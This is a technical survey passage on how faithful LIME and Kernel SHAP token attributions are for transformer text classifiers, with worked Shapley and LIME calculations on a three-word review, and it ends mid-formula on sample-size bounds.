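# LIME and Kernel SHAP on transformer language models: how faithful their token scores are, and how results differ across tasks

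## Token attributions and what it means for them to be faithful

LIME and Kernel SHAP are methods for explaining individual predictions of a machine-learning model. Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published LIME in 2016, and Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published Kernel SHAP in 2017. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Both methods give each token a score, called a token attribution, that is meant to show how much the token contributed to the prediction. Developers use these scores to find out what a model relies on, such as whether a sentiment classifier has learned to associate an actor's name with good reviews. The scores help only if they are faithful, meaning that they accurately reflect what the model depended on.

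It is hard to tell whether token scores are faithful just by looking at them. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, ran four attribution methods on one film-review sentence. The classifier was a version of BERT, a 2018 Google language model with 110 million parameters in its base size. A method based on the size of gradients gave the token "eastwood" the highest score, while LIME gave it the lowest. Part of this gap may come from how the scores are defined, since a gradient's size has no sign, while LIME gives negative scores to words that count against the predicted class. Even so, a developer who suspects that the model relies on names would find support only in the gradient scores, and would have to decide which method's scores to act on.

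Attribution methods often disagree about the same prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method depends on assumptions. LIME's scores depend on which altered texts count as "near" the original, and Kernel SHAP's scores depend on how a word's absence is defined.

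### From text to probability, and from probability to scores

A transformer classifier splits a text into tokens and turns each token into a vector of numbers, its embedding. A stack of layers then updates each vector with information from the others, using attention to compute how much weight each one gets. In encoder-only models such as BERT, attention uses the tokens on both sides of the one being updated. Decoder-only models such as GPT-4 and Llama use only the tokens that came before it (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Towards Transparent AI*). To classify the text, the model computes one number per class, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities.

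*Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) compares families of explanation methods using the review "This movie is great. I love it." A perturbation method masks "great", or replaces it with "OK", and measures how far the probability of "positive" falls. A gradient method calculates how fast the output would change with a tiny change in the embedding of "great". An attention method uses the attention weights that the model's layers gave to "great". Perturbation requires only the model's inputs and outputs, while the other two methods require access to its internals. LIME and Kernel SHAP are both perturbation methods. They run the model on many versions of the text with different words missing, then fit a weighted sum over the tokens to the results.

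### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separated faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation looks to people. Earlier work had often confused the two. Lyu and colleagues illustrate the difference with two extreme examples. A copy of all the model's weights would be a perfectly faithful explanation, but no reader could understand it. A list of the words people say they would rely on themselves, presented as an explanation of the model, would look entirely convincing but have nothing to do with the model.

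Ordinary models also show this gap between what a faithful attribution shows and what readers expect. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, trained BERT-base on RACE, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about reading passages, and it reached 65.7% accuracy. When they replaced every question with an empty string, the model kept its original answer in 64.0% of cases. A faithful attribution would give the question little weight for many of those answers, and most readers would think the attribution was wrong.

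Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because people who knew how the model reasoned would not need the explanation. Faithfulness matters most when someone acts on the explanation. A judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with a plausible but unfaithful rationale may be worse off than one who sees no rationale. They also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. A method might be faithful enough for film-review sentiment but not for question answering, and only tests on several tasks can show whether it is.

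### Measuring faithfulness by removing words

Nobody can look up a model's true reasons, so most tests remove words and watch the output. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined the two most widely used measures. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the model gives to its predicted class on the full text $x$, and let $R$ be the set of top-scored tokens. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \setminus R), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(R),$$

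where $x \setminus R$ is the text without those tokens and $p(R)$ is the probability when the model receives only those tokens. High comprehensiveness is good, because removing important words ought to hurt. Low sufficiency is good, because important words ought to be enough. Both lie between −1 and 1, and a negative comprehensiveness means that the model became more confident after losing the words that supposedly mattered.

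*The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (Zhou and Shah, 2022) includes the sentence "This movie is great, superb and beautiful". Suppose a model gives it a 0.98 probability of being positive, and an attribution ranks "great" highest. If removing "great" lowers the probability to 0.96, comprehensiveness is 0.02, which looks like failure. If keeping only "great" gives a probability of 0.93, sufficiency is 0.05, which is close to ideal. Comprehensiveness is low because the other two adjectives keep the probability high when "great" is removed. If removing all three lowers the probability to 0.55, comprehensiveness for the three together is 0.43.

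Evaluators therefore usually average over several sizes of $R$. With $K$ sizes, and $R_k$ the tokens selected at size $k$, DeYoung and colleagues compute

$$\frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{k=0}^{K}\bigl(p(x) - p(x \setminus R_k)\bigr),$$

and likewise for sufficiency. They use the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens. Zhou and Shah instead remove words one by one until none is left. Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, who score LIME and Kernel SHAP on generative models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, use 10 to 50% in steps of ten. These choices shift the numbers, so a value from one study cannot be set directly beside a value from another. On a sentence of twenty tokens, for instance, the top 1% is less than one token.

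The two measures can also contradict each other. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove this in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, using a model with four input features whose output never falls when a feature is added. With the output scaled so that the full input scores 1.00, three candidate explanations compare as follows.

| Features ranked on top | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
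|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

Sufficiency favours the pair of features 2 and 3, while comprehensiveness favours 3 and 4. The pair of features 1 and 2 comes last on both metrics, although these features cause the largest drops when removed one at a time (0.60 and 0.15). This happens for the same reason as with the three adjectives. Removing feature 3 or feature 4 alone causes a drop of at most 0.10, but removing both causes a drop of 0.95. Shanklin and colleagues take the conflict between the metrics as a sign that faithfulness is underspecified. A list of top words can be read as "the prediction depends on these" or as "these are enough for the prediction", and the right reading depends on how the list will be used.

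A related measure looks at a whole test set. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, mask 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100% of the tokens in each text, highest-scored first, and record the model's task performance $P_i$ (an F1 score, for example) at each level $i$. The area under this threshold-performance curve summarises how fast performance collapses. Their formula uses the drop,

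$$\text{AUC-TP} = \text{AUC}\bigl\{(i,\; P_0 - P_i) : i = 0, 10, \dots, 100\bigr\},$$

for which a larger area is better. If one plots the remaining performance $P_i$ instead, a smaller area is better. For a given model the two areas add up to a constant and so rank methods identically, but a reader has to know which of them a table contains. Task performance also depends on the correct labels, which Jacovi and Goldberg would keep out of a faithfulness test, since an explanation should account for a model's errors too.

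Faithfulness and plausibility can rank attribution methods differently. DeYoung and colleagues compared attributions for a BERT-based classifier of film reviews with the passages that annotators had marked. Attention weights matched the marked passages better than LIME did (0.417 against 0.280, where 1 is perfect and random scores reach 0.259). But LIME scored higher on comprehensiveness, at 0.187 against 0.129 for attention and 0.058 for random scores. On an inference task, LIME scored higher than attention on both measures, so neither high nor low agreement with people reliably indicates faithfulness. The study did not test Kernel SHAP.

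### Planting words whose importance is known

The alternative is to test attributions on a model for which the most important tokens are known in advance. Bastings and colleagues add examples to a training set in which an invented token determines the label, train a model on the combined data, and check that it has learned the rule. Their models scored close to 100% on new texts containing the planted tokens, while models trained only on the original data scored 50%, no better than guessing. The planted tokens must therefore matter most, and a faithful attribution should rank them at the top. Precision at $k$ measures the share of the $k$ planted tokens that appear among the top $k$ scores, and mean rank measures how far down the ranking one must go to find them all.

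This test doesn't require removing words or asking people for their opinions. Its weakness is that a planted token is a cleaner signal than most of what a model learns from natural text. Lyu and colleagues therefore class such tests as sanity checks. Failing one is evidence against a method, but passing does not show that the method is faithful on ordinary inputs.

### When the test resembles the method

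LIME and Kernel SHAP remove words and record how the model's output changes, and so do the faithfulness measures comprehensiveness, sufficiency and threshold-performance area. Ju and colleagues object that such a measure is itself an attribution method. For example, deleting a single token and recording the drop is the leave-one-out method. A high faithfulness score may therefore mean only that two attribution methods resemble each other.

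They demonstrated the problem on short film-review sentences with a BERT-base classifier. Leave-one-out scores a word by deleting it, while Marg averages over the words that BERT predicts as likely replacements. HEDGE scores a span of text by replacing everything else with padding. The table gives the average drop in the predicted class's probability (higher is better) under three versions of the test.

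| What the test does to words | Leave-one-out | Marg | HEDGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the important ones | **0.541** | 0.477 | 0.466 |
| Replaces the important ones with words BERT proposes | 0.378 | **0.391** | 0.324 |
| Pads out the unimportant ones | 0.935 | 0.928 | **0.978** |

Each of the three methods scores best on the test that most resembles how it works. None of them is LIME or Kernel SHAP, but a removal test may likewise favor those two over gradients or attention, because they compute their scores by removing tokens.

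Zhou and Shah argue that if comprehensiveness and sufficiency define a good explanation, one can search directly for the token ranking that optimises them instead of using an attribution method. On sentiment sentences with RoBERTa-base, a 2019 relative of BERT, their search reached a comprehensiveness of 0.740, compared with 0.682 for LIME, 0.612 for a method they list only as SHAP, and 0.218 for random scores. They think the search does more than exploit the two metrics, because its explanations also performed reasonably well on other measures and on tests with known answers.

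LIME's margin over random scores shows that its ranking carries information about how the model reacts to deletions. It is unclear whether that reaction reveals what the model used in the intact sentence, because a text with half its words missing may be unlike anything in training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an attribution as faithful if it predicts the effects of a set of interventions within some tolerance, and if training prepared the model for those interventions. LIME can meet the first condition and fail the second, and a removal test that deletes words in the same way would not detect the failure. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) adds that removal tests may penalise some methods unfairly, because different methods' scores lead to different amounts of lost information.

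### The tasks, and the evidence each one calls for

SST-2, from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, consists of film-review sentences of about 20 tokens, each labeled positive or negative. In "a sometimes tedious film", the single word "tedious" makes the sentence negative. One score per word suits this case well, and a method that fails here is unlikely to do better on other tasks.

**Long reviews.** IMDB reviews have the same two labels and are about ten times as long. A typical one praises the acting, complains about the plot and gives an overall verdict, so the evidence is spread over many weak words and removing any one of them changes little. But Bastings and colleagues cite findings that when a review contains a rating such as "7 / 10", BERT classifiers' predictions depend mostly on that rating, whose tokens mean little individually. The separate Movie Reviews dataset, which annotators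 have marked up, has even longer texts, averaging 835 tokens in the test set that Atanasova and colleagues used.

In SNLI, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, a model decides whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. For example, the premise "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" contradicts "An adult is walking away, empty-handed". The contradiction depends on "holds a stick" and "empty-handed" together, and Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, notes that separate token scores cannot express such a link. Models can also perform decently without using the link, as classifiers that see only the hypothesis do. If a model ignores the premise, a faithful attribution would give the premise tokens scores near zero. The e-SNLI dataset adds annotators' highlights to SNLI. Annotators had to highlight words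 in both sentences for a contradiction but could highlight words only in the hypothesis for a neutral pair, so a plausibility score on e-SNLI partly reflects those rules.

**Hate speech and toxicity.** In the Wikipedia toxicity data that Bastings and colleagues used, 9% of comments are labeled toxic, and one toxic phrase is enough for that label. The evidence is again one strong word or phrase, but it may be deep inside a long text, such as a slur after three civil sentences. Classifiers also tend to rely too much on identity words, and may flag a harmless sentence in which the writer mentions being gay. An attribution that highlights "gay" there may accurately show what the model relied on, even though the word seems a bad reason for the label.

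**Grammatical acceptability.** CoLA, the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability, collects sentences from linguistics publications, and the model judges whether each is well formed. "The cats sleeps on the sofa" is not, because "cats" and "sleeps" don't agree, which is a relation within one sentence. Removing a word to measure its importance is particularly problematic in this task because the removal can itself change whether the sentence is well formed. Deleting "on" from a correct sentence makes it ungrammatical whether or not "on" had any special role in the original judgement.

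## How LIME and Kernel SHAP score the words of one sentence

Suppose a perturbation method is used to explain how a sentiment classifier scores the review "not very good". The method removes words from the review, and the words that remain form a coalition $S$. The value function $v(S)$ gives the model's output for that coalition. Three words have $2^3 = 8$ coalitions, listed below with invented probabilities.

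| Words kept | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| none | 0.5 |
| not | 0.3 |
| very | 0.5 |
| good | 0.9 |
| not, very | 0.3 |
| not, good | 0.2 |
| very, good | 0.9 |
| not, very, good | 0.2 |

The word "very" never changes the output. "Good" raises the probability by 0.4 when it stands alone, but lowers it by 0.1 when "not" is present. Any method that gives "good" a single score must combine these two effects.

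*Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) describes such methods by three choices: how to remove words, which output to observe, and how to summarise the outputs as scores. The table fixes the first two, so the methods can differ here only in how they summarise. Leave-one-out has the simplest summary and uses only four of the eight rows. It subtracts the output without the word from the full text's output, which gives 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.7 for "not", 0.2 − 0.2 = 0 for "very" and 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 for "good".

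### How LIME computes its scores

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, set themselves the goal of local fidelity, meaning that an explanation should match the model's behaviour in the vicinity of one input. LIME pursues this goal by fitting a surrogate model, a simple model that imitates the classifier on texts similar to the original. For text the surrogate is a weighted sum,

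$$g(z) = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{d} \beta_j z_j,$$

where $d$ is the number of distinct words and $z_j$ is 1 if word $j$ is present and 0 if it is absent. The coefficients $\beta_j$ are the scores. Mardaoui and Garreau (2021), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, set out how the standard implementation finds them:

1. Draw a number $s$ between 1 and $d$, with every number equally likely.
2. Choose $s$ of the distinct words at random and delete them. Every copy of a chosen word goes, so a text with ten occurrences of "good" loses all ten at once.
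3. Run the model on the shortened text and record the probability of the class in question.
4. Give the sample a weight that falls as more words go missing.
5. After 5,000 samples, the default number, fit the surrogate by ridge regression, which is least squares with a small penalty on large coefficients.

The weight depends on the cosine distance between the vector $z$ and a vector of ones, which represents the full text. That distance works out at $1 - \sqrt{1 - s/d}$, so the weight is

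$$\pi = \exp\left(-\frac{\bigl(1 - \sqrt{1 - s/d}\bigr)^2}{2\nu^2}\right),$$

with a kernel width $\nu$ of 0.25 by default. In "not very good", a sample that has lost one word has a weight of 0.76, a sample that has lost two has 0.24, and the empty text has 0.0003. The regression then minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i \bigl(y_i - g(z_i)\bigr)^2 + \lambda \lVert \beta \rVert^2,$$

where $y_i$ is the recorded probability and $\lambda = 1$. The penalty hardly matters with 5,000 samples of a short text, and in this example it moves no score by more than about 0.002. Ribeiro and colleagues used a slightly different procedure in their paper. They first selected a fixed number $K$ of words with the Lasso, a regression that sets many coefficients to zero, and then fitted ordinary least squares to those words alone.

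With unlimited samples, LIME's scores for the example are −0.49 for "not", +0.09 for "very" and +0.11 for "good", with an intercept $\beta_0$ of 0.67. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest reporting how well the surrogate fits its samples as an estimate of faithfulness. The fit is good here, with the surrogate accounting for 89% of the weighted variance in the outputs. But the surrogate predicts 0.37 for the full review, where the model gives 0.2, and it gives "very" a positive score even though the word has no effect on any coalition.

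"Very" gets a positive score because of how LIME weights the coalitions. No weighted sum can reproduce the interaction between "not" and "good", so the surrogate must get some coalitions wrong. If all coalitions of one or two words had equal weight and the empty text had none, the surrogate would overestimate both "not good" and "very" by 0.17, and "very" would score exactly zero. But LIME gives "not good" about three times the weight of "very" alone, because "not good" is missing fewer words. The regression therefore reduces the error on "not good" at the expense of a larger error on "very". It does this by lowering the scores of "not" and "good" and raising the score of "very", which doesn't affect the estimate for "not good".

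This effect is large because the review is short. Mardaoui and Garreau studied models that check whether certain words are all present, and proved that with a wide kernel the scores of irrelevant words shrink roughly in proportion to $1/d$. In a thirty-word sentence, such a score would usually be small but not zero.

The kernel width also affects the scores, and Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose it. An infinitely wide kernel, which weights every sample equally, would change the three scores to −0.37, +0.08 and +0.23, more than doubling the score of "good". In one of their experiments, the score of "came" was negative at a width of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2.

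Other software uses the name LIME for procedures with different settings. *Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) presents a library of explanation methods for transformers. By default, its version of LIME draws 100 samples, removes words with probability 0.5 and explains a logit instead of a probability. If the words of a twenty-word sentence are removed independently at this rate, only about one sample in 5,000 loses two words or fewer, compared with 10% of samples under the standard sampling scheme. Two studies can therefore both report results for LIME even though their surrogates were fitted to very different texts.

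### Shapley values

Kernel SHAP estimates Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley introduced to cooperative game theory in the early 1950s as a way to divide a group's earnings among its members. For text, the words correspond to the members and the model's output to the earnings. A word's Shapley value is the change in the output when that word is added, averaged over all the orders in which the words could be added to an empty text.

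The words in "not very good" can be added in six orders. Adding "not" changes the probability by −0.2 in the three orders where it comes before "good" and by −0.7 in the three where it comes after, for an average of −0.45. Adding "good" changes the probability by +0.4 when it comes before "not" and by −0.1 when it comes after, for an average of +0.15. Adding "very" doesn't change the probability in any order.

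Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, use the equivalent formula over coalitions. With $D$ for the full set of $d$ words,

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the words in $S$ come before word $i$. For "not", it is 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 each for "very" and "good", and 1/3 for "very good". The sum is (1/3)(−0.2) + (1/6)(−0.2) + (1/6)(−0.7) + (1/3)(−0.7) = −0.45, as before.

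Four axioms single out this formula among all ways of dividing the output, as Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, recall:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to the difference between the full text and the empty text. Here −0.45 + 0 + 0.15 = −0.3, which is 0.2 − 0.5.
- Symmetry: two words that have the same effect on every coalition get the same score.
- Dummy: a word that never changes the output gets zero.
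- Linearity: if one adds the outputs of two models, the scores add up too.

Leave-one-out breaks the first axiom because its scores add up to −0.8. LIME's score for "very" breaks the dummy axiom, although Mardaoui and Garreau prove that LIME satisfies linearity.

Lundberg and Lee prove a similar uniqueness result from three properties. Local accuracy requires the scores and a base value to add up to the model's output for the full text. Missingness requires a feature absent from the original input to score zero. Consistency requires that if the model changes so that a word's marginal effect stays the same or rises in every coalition, the word's score does not fall. They conclude that LIME, whose weights are chosen heuristically, must violate local accuracy or consistency. The surrogate's 0.37 for a text that the model scores at 0.2 violates local accuracy.

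These proofs establish which formula follows from the axioms, but they don't settle whether a particular user needs scores that satisfy them. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) calls the Shapley value the most complete summary of how a model works, but warns that it may be hard for users to interpret and takes much longer to compute than the fastest alternatives.

### How Kernel SHAP turns Shapley values into a regression

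The Shapley formula requires every coalition, and a sentence of twenty words has 1,048,576 of them. Kernel SHAP uses the fact that Shapley values are also the solution of a weighted least-squares problem, a result that Fumagalli and colleagues credit to Charnes and co-authors in 1988. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, write the problem as

$$\min_{\beta_1, \dots, \beta_d} \sum_{0 < |S| < d} \mu(S) \Bigl(v(\emptyset) + \sum_{i \in S} \beta_i - v(S)\Bigr)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i=1}^{d} \beta_i = v(D) - v(\emptyset),$$

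with the Shapley kernel as the weight:

$$\mu(S) = \frac{d - 1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d - |S|)}.$$

The denominator is zero for the empty coalition and the full text, so their weights are infinite and the surrogate must match the model exactly on both. The constraint and the fixed starting value $v(\emptyset)$ ensure this. Software can use the constraint to eliminate a variable, or replace the infinite weights with a large constant such as one million, as *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* (2024) notes.

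With three words, the kernel gives all six remaining coalitions the same weight, 1/3, and the regression can be solved by hand. The coalition "not" has an output 0.2 below that of the empty text, so a score of −0.2 for "not" would fit it exactly. The coalition "very good" has an output 0.4 above that of the empty text. Since all three scores must add up to −0.3, "not" would need a score of −0.7 to fit this coalition. The least-squares score is the midpoint, −0.45. The two values for "very" are both 0, and those for "good" are +0.4 and −0.1, with a midpoint of +0.15. The three midpoints add up to −0.3, so they satisfy the constraint, and they equal the Shapley values.

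On longer texts, Kernel SHAP strongly favours very small and very large coalitions. In a sentence of twenty words, a coalition of one word or of nineteen has a weight of 0.05, almost 50,000 times the weight of a coalition of ten. The far greater number of ten-word coalitions offsets much of this difference, but the one-word coalitions together still have about five times the total weight of the ten-word ones. LIME's kernel favours only texts with few words missing. It gives a text with one of twenty words missing a weight of 0.99, a text with ten missing 0.50, and a text with nineteen missing 0.008. Texts reduced to a single word therefore strongly influence Kernel SHAP's scores but have almost no influence on LIME's.

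Kernel SHAP returns exact Shapley values when it evaluates every coalition. Otherwise, as Covert and Lee describe it, it samples coalitions with probability proportional to the kernel and solves the same problem on the sample. The implementation in SHAP, Lundberg's Python library, runs the model $2d + 2048$ times by default. That is enough to cover all eight coalitions of "not very good", but for a twenty-word sentence the 2,088 runs cover only 0.2% of the coalitions, so the scores have sampling error. Since version 0.47, the library also selects ten features by default. Ten words of a twenty-word sentence then score zero whether or not the model used them, and checking efficiency alone can't reveal this because the other ten scores still add up to the right total.

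### Three sets of scores for one model

| Method | not | very | good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | −0.70 | 0 | −0.10 |
| Kernel SHAP, all coalitions | −0.45 | 0 | +0.15 |
| LIME, default weights, unlimited samples | −0.49 | +0.09 | +0.11 |

All three methods attribute the negative prediction mainly to "not". They differ on "good", which counts against "positive" in leave-one-out and in favour of it in the other two. Sampling noise cannot explain the difference, because every number in the table is exact up to rounding.

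The reason is easiest to see after rewriting the value function. With 1 for a word that is present and 0 for one that is absent, the eight probabilities equal

$$v = 0.5 - 0.2\,\text{not} + 0.4\,\text{good} - 0.5\,(\text{not} \times \text{good}).$$

All three methods treat the separate effects, −0.2 and +0.4, the same way. They differ in how they divide the joint effect of −0.5, which occurs only when both words are present. Leave-one-out assigns the full −0.5 to each word, because removing either one eliminates the joint effect. The Shapley value assigns half to each. LIME assigns −0.29 to each and +0.09 to "very". If the joint effect were zero, all three methods would return −0.2, 0 and +0.4.

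Leave-one-out measures how the model's output changes when one word is deleted from the full review. Deleting "good" would raise the probability of "positive" from 0.2 to 0.3, so "good" gets a negative score. The Shapley value averages a word's effect across all stages of building up the text, including stages where "not" is still missing and "good" is clearly positive. LIME's score is a slope, the average change associated with a word across shortened versions of the review, most of which are close to the original.

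Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show more generally that LIME, Kernel SHAP and occlusion, a relative of leave-one-out, all fit a linear model to the classifier but use different neighbourhoods of altered inputs. One can test the example's scores by using them to reconstruct the model's outputs. Leave-one-out starts from the output for the full text and subtracts the scores of the missing words. Kernel SHAP starts from the output for the empty text, 0.5, and adds the scores of the words present. LIME also adds the scores of the words present, but starts from its intercept of 0.67.

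| Words kept | Model | Leave-one-out | Kernel SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| not | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| very | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| good | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| not, very | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.26 |
| not, good | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| very, good | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| not, very, good | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.37 |

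Leave-one-out is exact when one word is deleted but off by 0.5 when both "not" and "good" are deleted. Kernel SHAP is exact for the full and the empty text and off by 0.25 on four of the coalitions in between. LIME matches no row exactly, but it is within 0.08 on the rows with one word missing, which it weights most heavily.

Han and colleagues prove a "no free lunch" theorem about such trade-offs. When a linear surrogate cannot reproduce the model everywhere, an explanation that fits one neighbourhood well must fit some other neighbourhood badly. They conclude that it is futile to look for the best explanation before specifying the neighbourhood. Claims of faithfulness also need to specify the neighbourhood. For example, leave-one-out scores for "not very good" give the exact effect of removing any one word but are a poor guide to the effect of removing two.

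The removal tests from the previous section do not show which ranking is more faithful either, because they disagree. The model predicts "negative" with probability 0.8 for the full sentence. Leave-one-out ranks "not" and "good" as the two strongest reasons for that prediction, while LIME and Kernel SHAP rank "not" and "very" highest. Removing "not" and "good" leaves "very" and lowers the probability of "negative" to 0.5, for a comprehensiveness of 0.3. Removing "not" and "very" leaves "good" and lowers it to 0.1, for a comprehensiveness of 0.7, so LIME and Kernel SHAP do better on this measure. But leave-one-out does better on sufficiency, because "not good" alone still gives 0.8, for a sufficiency of 0, while "not very" alone gives 0.7, for a sufficiency of 0.1.

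### Probabilities or logits

So far the value function has been the probability of "positive". It could also be a logit or the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which with two classes equal the difference between the two logits. Ribeiro and colleagues explain a probability. Kernel SHAP in the SHAP library explains whatever the user's function returns, with an option to convert a probability to log-odds. Poché and colleagues chose logits as Interpreto's default.

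Because probabilities cannot exceed 1, words can interact on the probability scale even when the model just adds their effects on the log-odds. Suppose an empty review has log-odds of 0, and "superb" and "beautiful" each add 2. The probability of "positive" is 0.50 with neither word, 0.88 with one and 0.98 with both. On the log-odds scale, leave-one-out and the Shapley value both give each word a score of 2. On the probability scale, leave-one-out gives each word 0.10, because it measures only how much a word adds when the other is already present. The Shapley value gives each word 0.24, because it also counts the larger increase when the word is added first.

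*Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) derives a similar result for models that turn a weighted sum of features into a probability. On the log-odds scale, a feature's Shapley value depends only on that feature, but on the probability scale it also depends on the values of all the others. The SHAP documentation accordingly describes log-odds as "more naturally additive".

Log-odds also have a drawback, because they magnify changes near certainty. A word that moves the probability from 0.98 to 0.998 adds 2.3 to the log-odds, the same as a word that moves it from 0.50 to 0.91. A user who cares about decisions is unlikely to consider the two words equally important. In "not very good", the choice of scale matters little, because the Shapley values in log-odds (−2.22, 0 and +0.83) have the same signs and ranking as before.

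The choice between logits and probabilities also matters when there are more than two classes. Poché and colleagues prefer logits because converting them to probabilities makes each class's score depend on the others. Suppose an entailment model gives equal logits to "entailment", "neutral" and "contradiction", so each has a probability of 0.33. If a word lowers only the "contradiction" logit, by 2, the probability of "entailment" rises to 0.47 although its logit hasn't changed. The word then gets a positive score for "entailment" if the method explains the probability, but zero if it explains the logit. Using logits has a drawback too, because a word that raises all three equally gets a positive score for each class without changing any probability.

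Comparisons between methods are harder to interpret when the methods explain different outputs. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025), for example, computes gradient-based attributions from the next word's logit but erasure scores from its probability. DeYoung and colleagues' definitions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency also use probabilities. A method that explains logits can therefore score poorly on such a test even if it describes the logits accurately.

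The value function also depends on what it means for a word to be absent. According to Sarpong and Commey, the value function is often the most consequential choice in a Shapley-based explanation, and it has two main versions. The interventional version fills the gap with reference values regardless of the remaining words. The conditional version averages over the values that are likely given the remaining words, so for "not very ___" it would favour words that often follow "not very". The two versions agree only if the features are independent, which words in a sentence are not. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values by the conditional version, but then assume independence to make the computation practical. Text LIME deletes words without replacing them. Using the eight probabilities above for both LIME and Kernel SHAP assumes that they remove words in the same way. In practice they often do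 not, and their scores may differ for that reason alone.

### Words or tokens

LIME and Kernel SHAP can remove and score tokens, words or whole sentences. Poché and colleagues made words the default unit in Interpreto because pieces of words are hard to interpret.

There are two ways to score a word that consists of several tokens. One is to score the tokens separately and add up the results, as *Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025) does with SHAP values for news classifiers. This requires working out where words begin and end, and the study needed extra rules to repair merged strings such as "nationalismfueled". The other is to remove all of the word's tokens together, as *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) does for entailment models. That paper uses Shapley value sampling, an estimator that averages over random orders instead of fitting a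 regression.

Adding up a word's token scores and removing whole words can give different results even when every Shapley value is exact. Suppose a tokenizer splits "hardly unwatchable" into "hardly", "unwatch" and "able", and the output drops by 0.6 only when all three tokens are present. Each token then has a Shapley value of −0.2. Removing whole words gives each word −0.3. Adding up the tokens gives "hardly" −0.2 and "unwatchable" −0.4, which is twice as large only because the tokenizer split "unwatchable" in two.

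Larger units also reduce the number of coalitions. *More Than Words* (Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) compares token scores with sentence scores for text classifiers, including a BERT model of film reviews. A review of ten sentences has 1,024 coalitions of sentences, few enough to evaluate them all, whereas a review of 200 tokens has about $10^{60}$ coalitions of tokens. Zafar and colleagues found that SHAP's sentence scores varied less between repeated runs than its token scores. However, a sentence score cannot show which word in the sentence mattered.

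Standard text LIME gives one score to each distinct word, so in "not good, not bad" it removes both copies of "not" together and gives them the same score. This suits a classifier that only counts words, but a transformer can respond differently to each copy. ferret, a toolkit for comparing explanations of transformer models, instead runs LIME on the sequence of tokens and scores each position separately, so it could give the first "not" a negative score and the second a positive one.

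## How many samples, and which ones, a stable score needs

LIME and Kernel SHAP estimate each word's score from a sample of shortened texts. The estimate may be far from the score the method is meant to compute, and using more samples reduces this error. But even the exact score may be a poor description of what the model depends on, however many samples are used.

LIME's scores for "not very good" show both errors. With unlimited samples, "very" scores +0.088 and "good" scores +0.107, although "very" never changes the output. At LIME's default of 5,000 samples, the usual large-sample formula for a weighted regression gives standard errors of about 0.004 and 0.006, so almost every run ranks "good" above "very". At 100 samples, the standard errors are about 0.03 and 0.04, and "very" scores higher than "good" in roughly a quarter of runs. Going from 100 samples to 5,000 therefore fixes the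 ranking, but the score of "very" still settles near 0.09 instead of zero.

### Sample size and kernel width in LIME

Mardaoui and Garreau proved that LIME's scores do settle on a fixed target. Let $\hat\beta_n$ be the scores from $n$ samples and $\beta$ the target. For a model that outputs a probability, the distance between the two is below $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1 - \eta$ once

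$$n \gtrsim d^9\, e^{10/\nu^2}\, \frac{\log(8d/\eta)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

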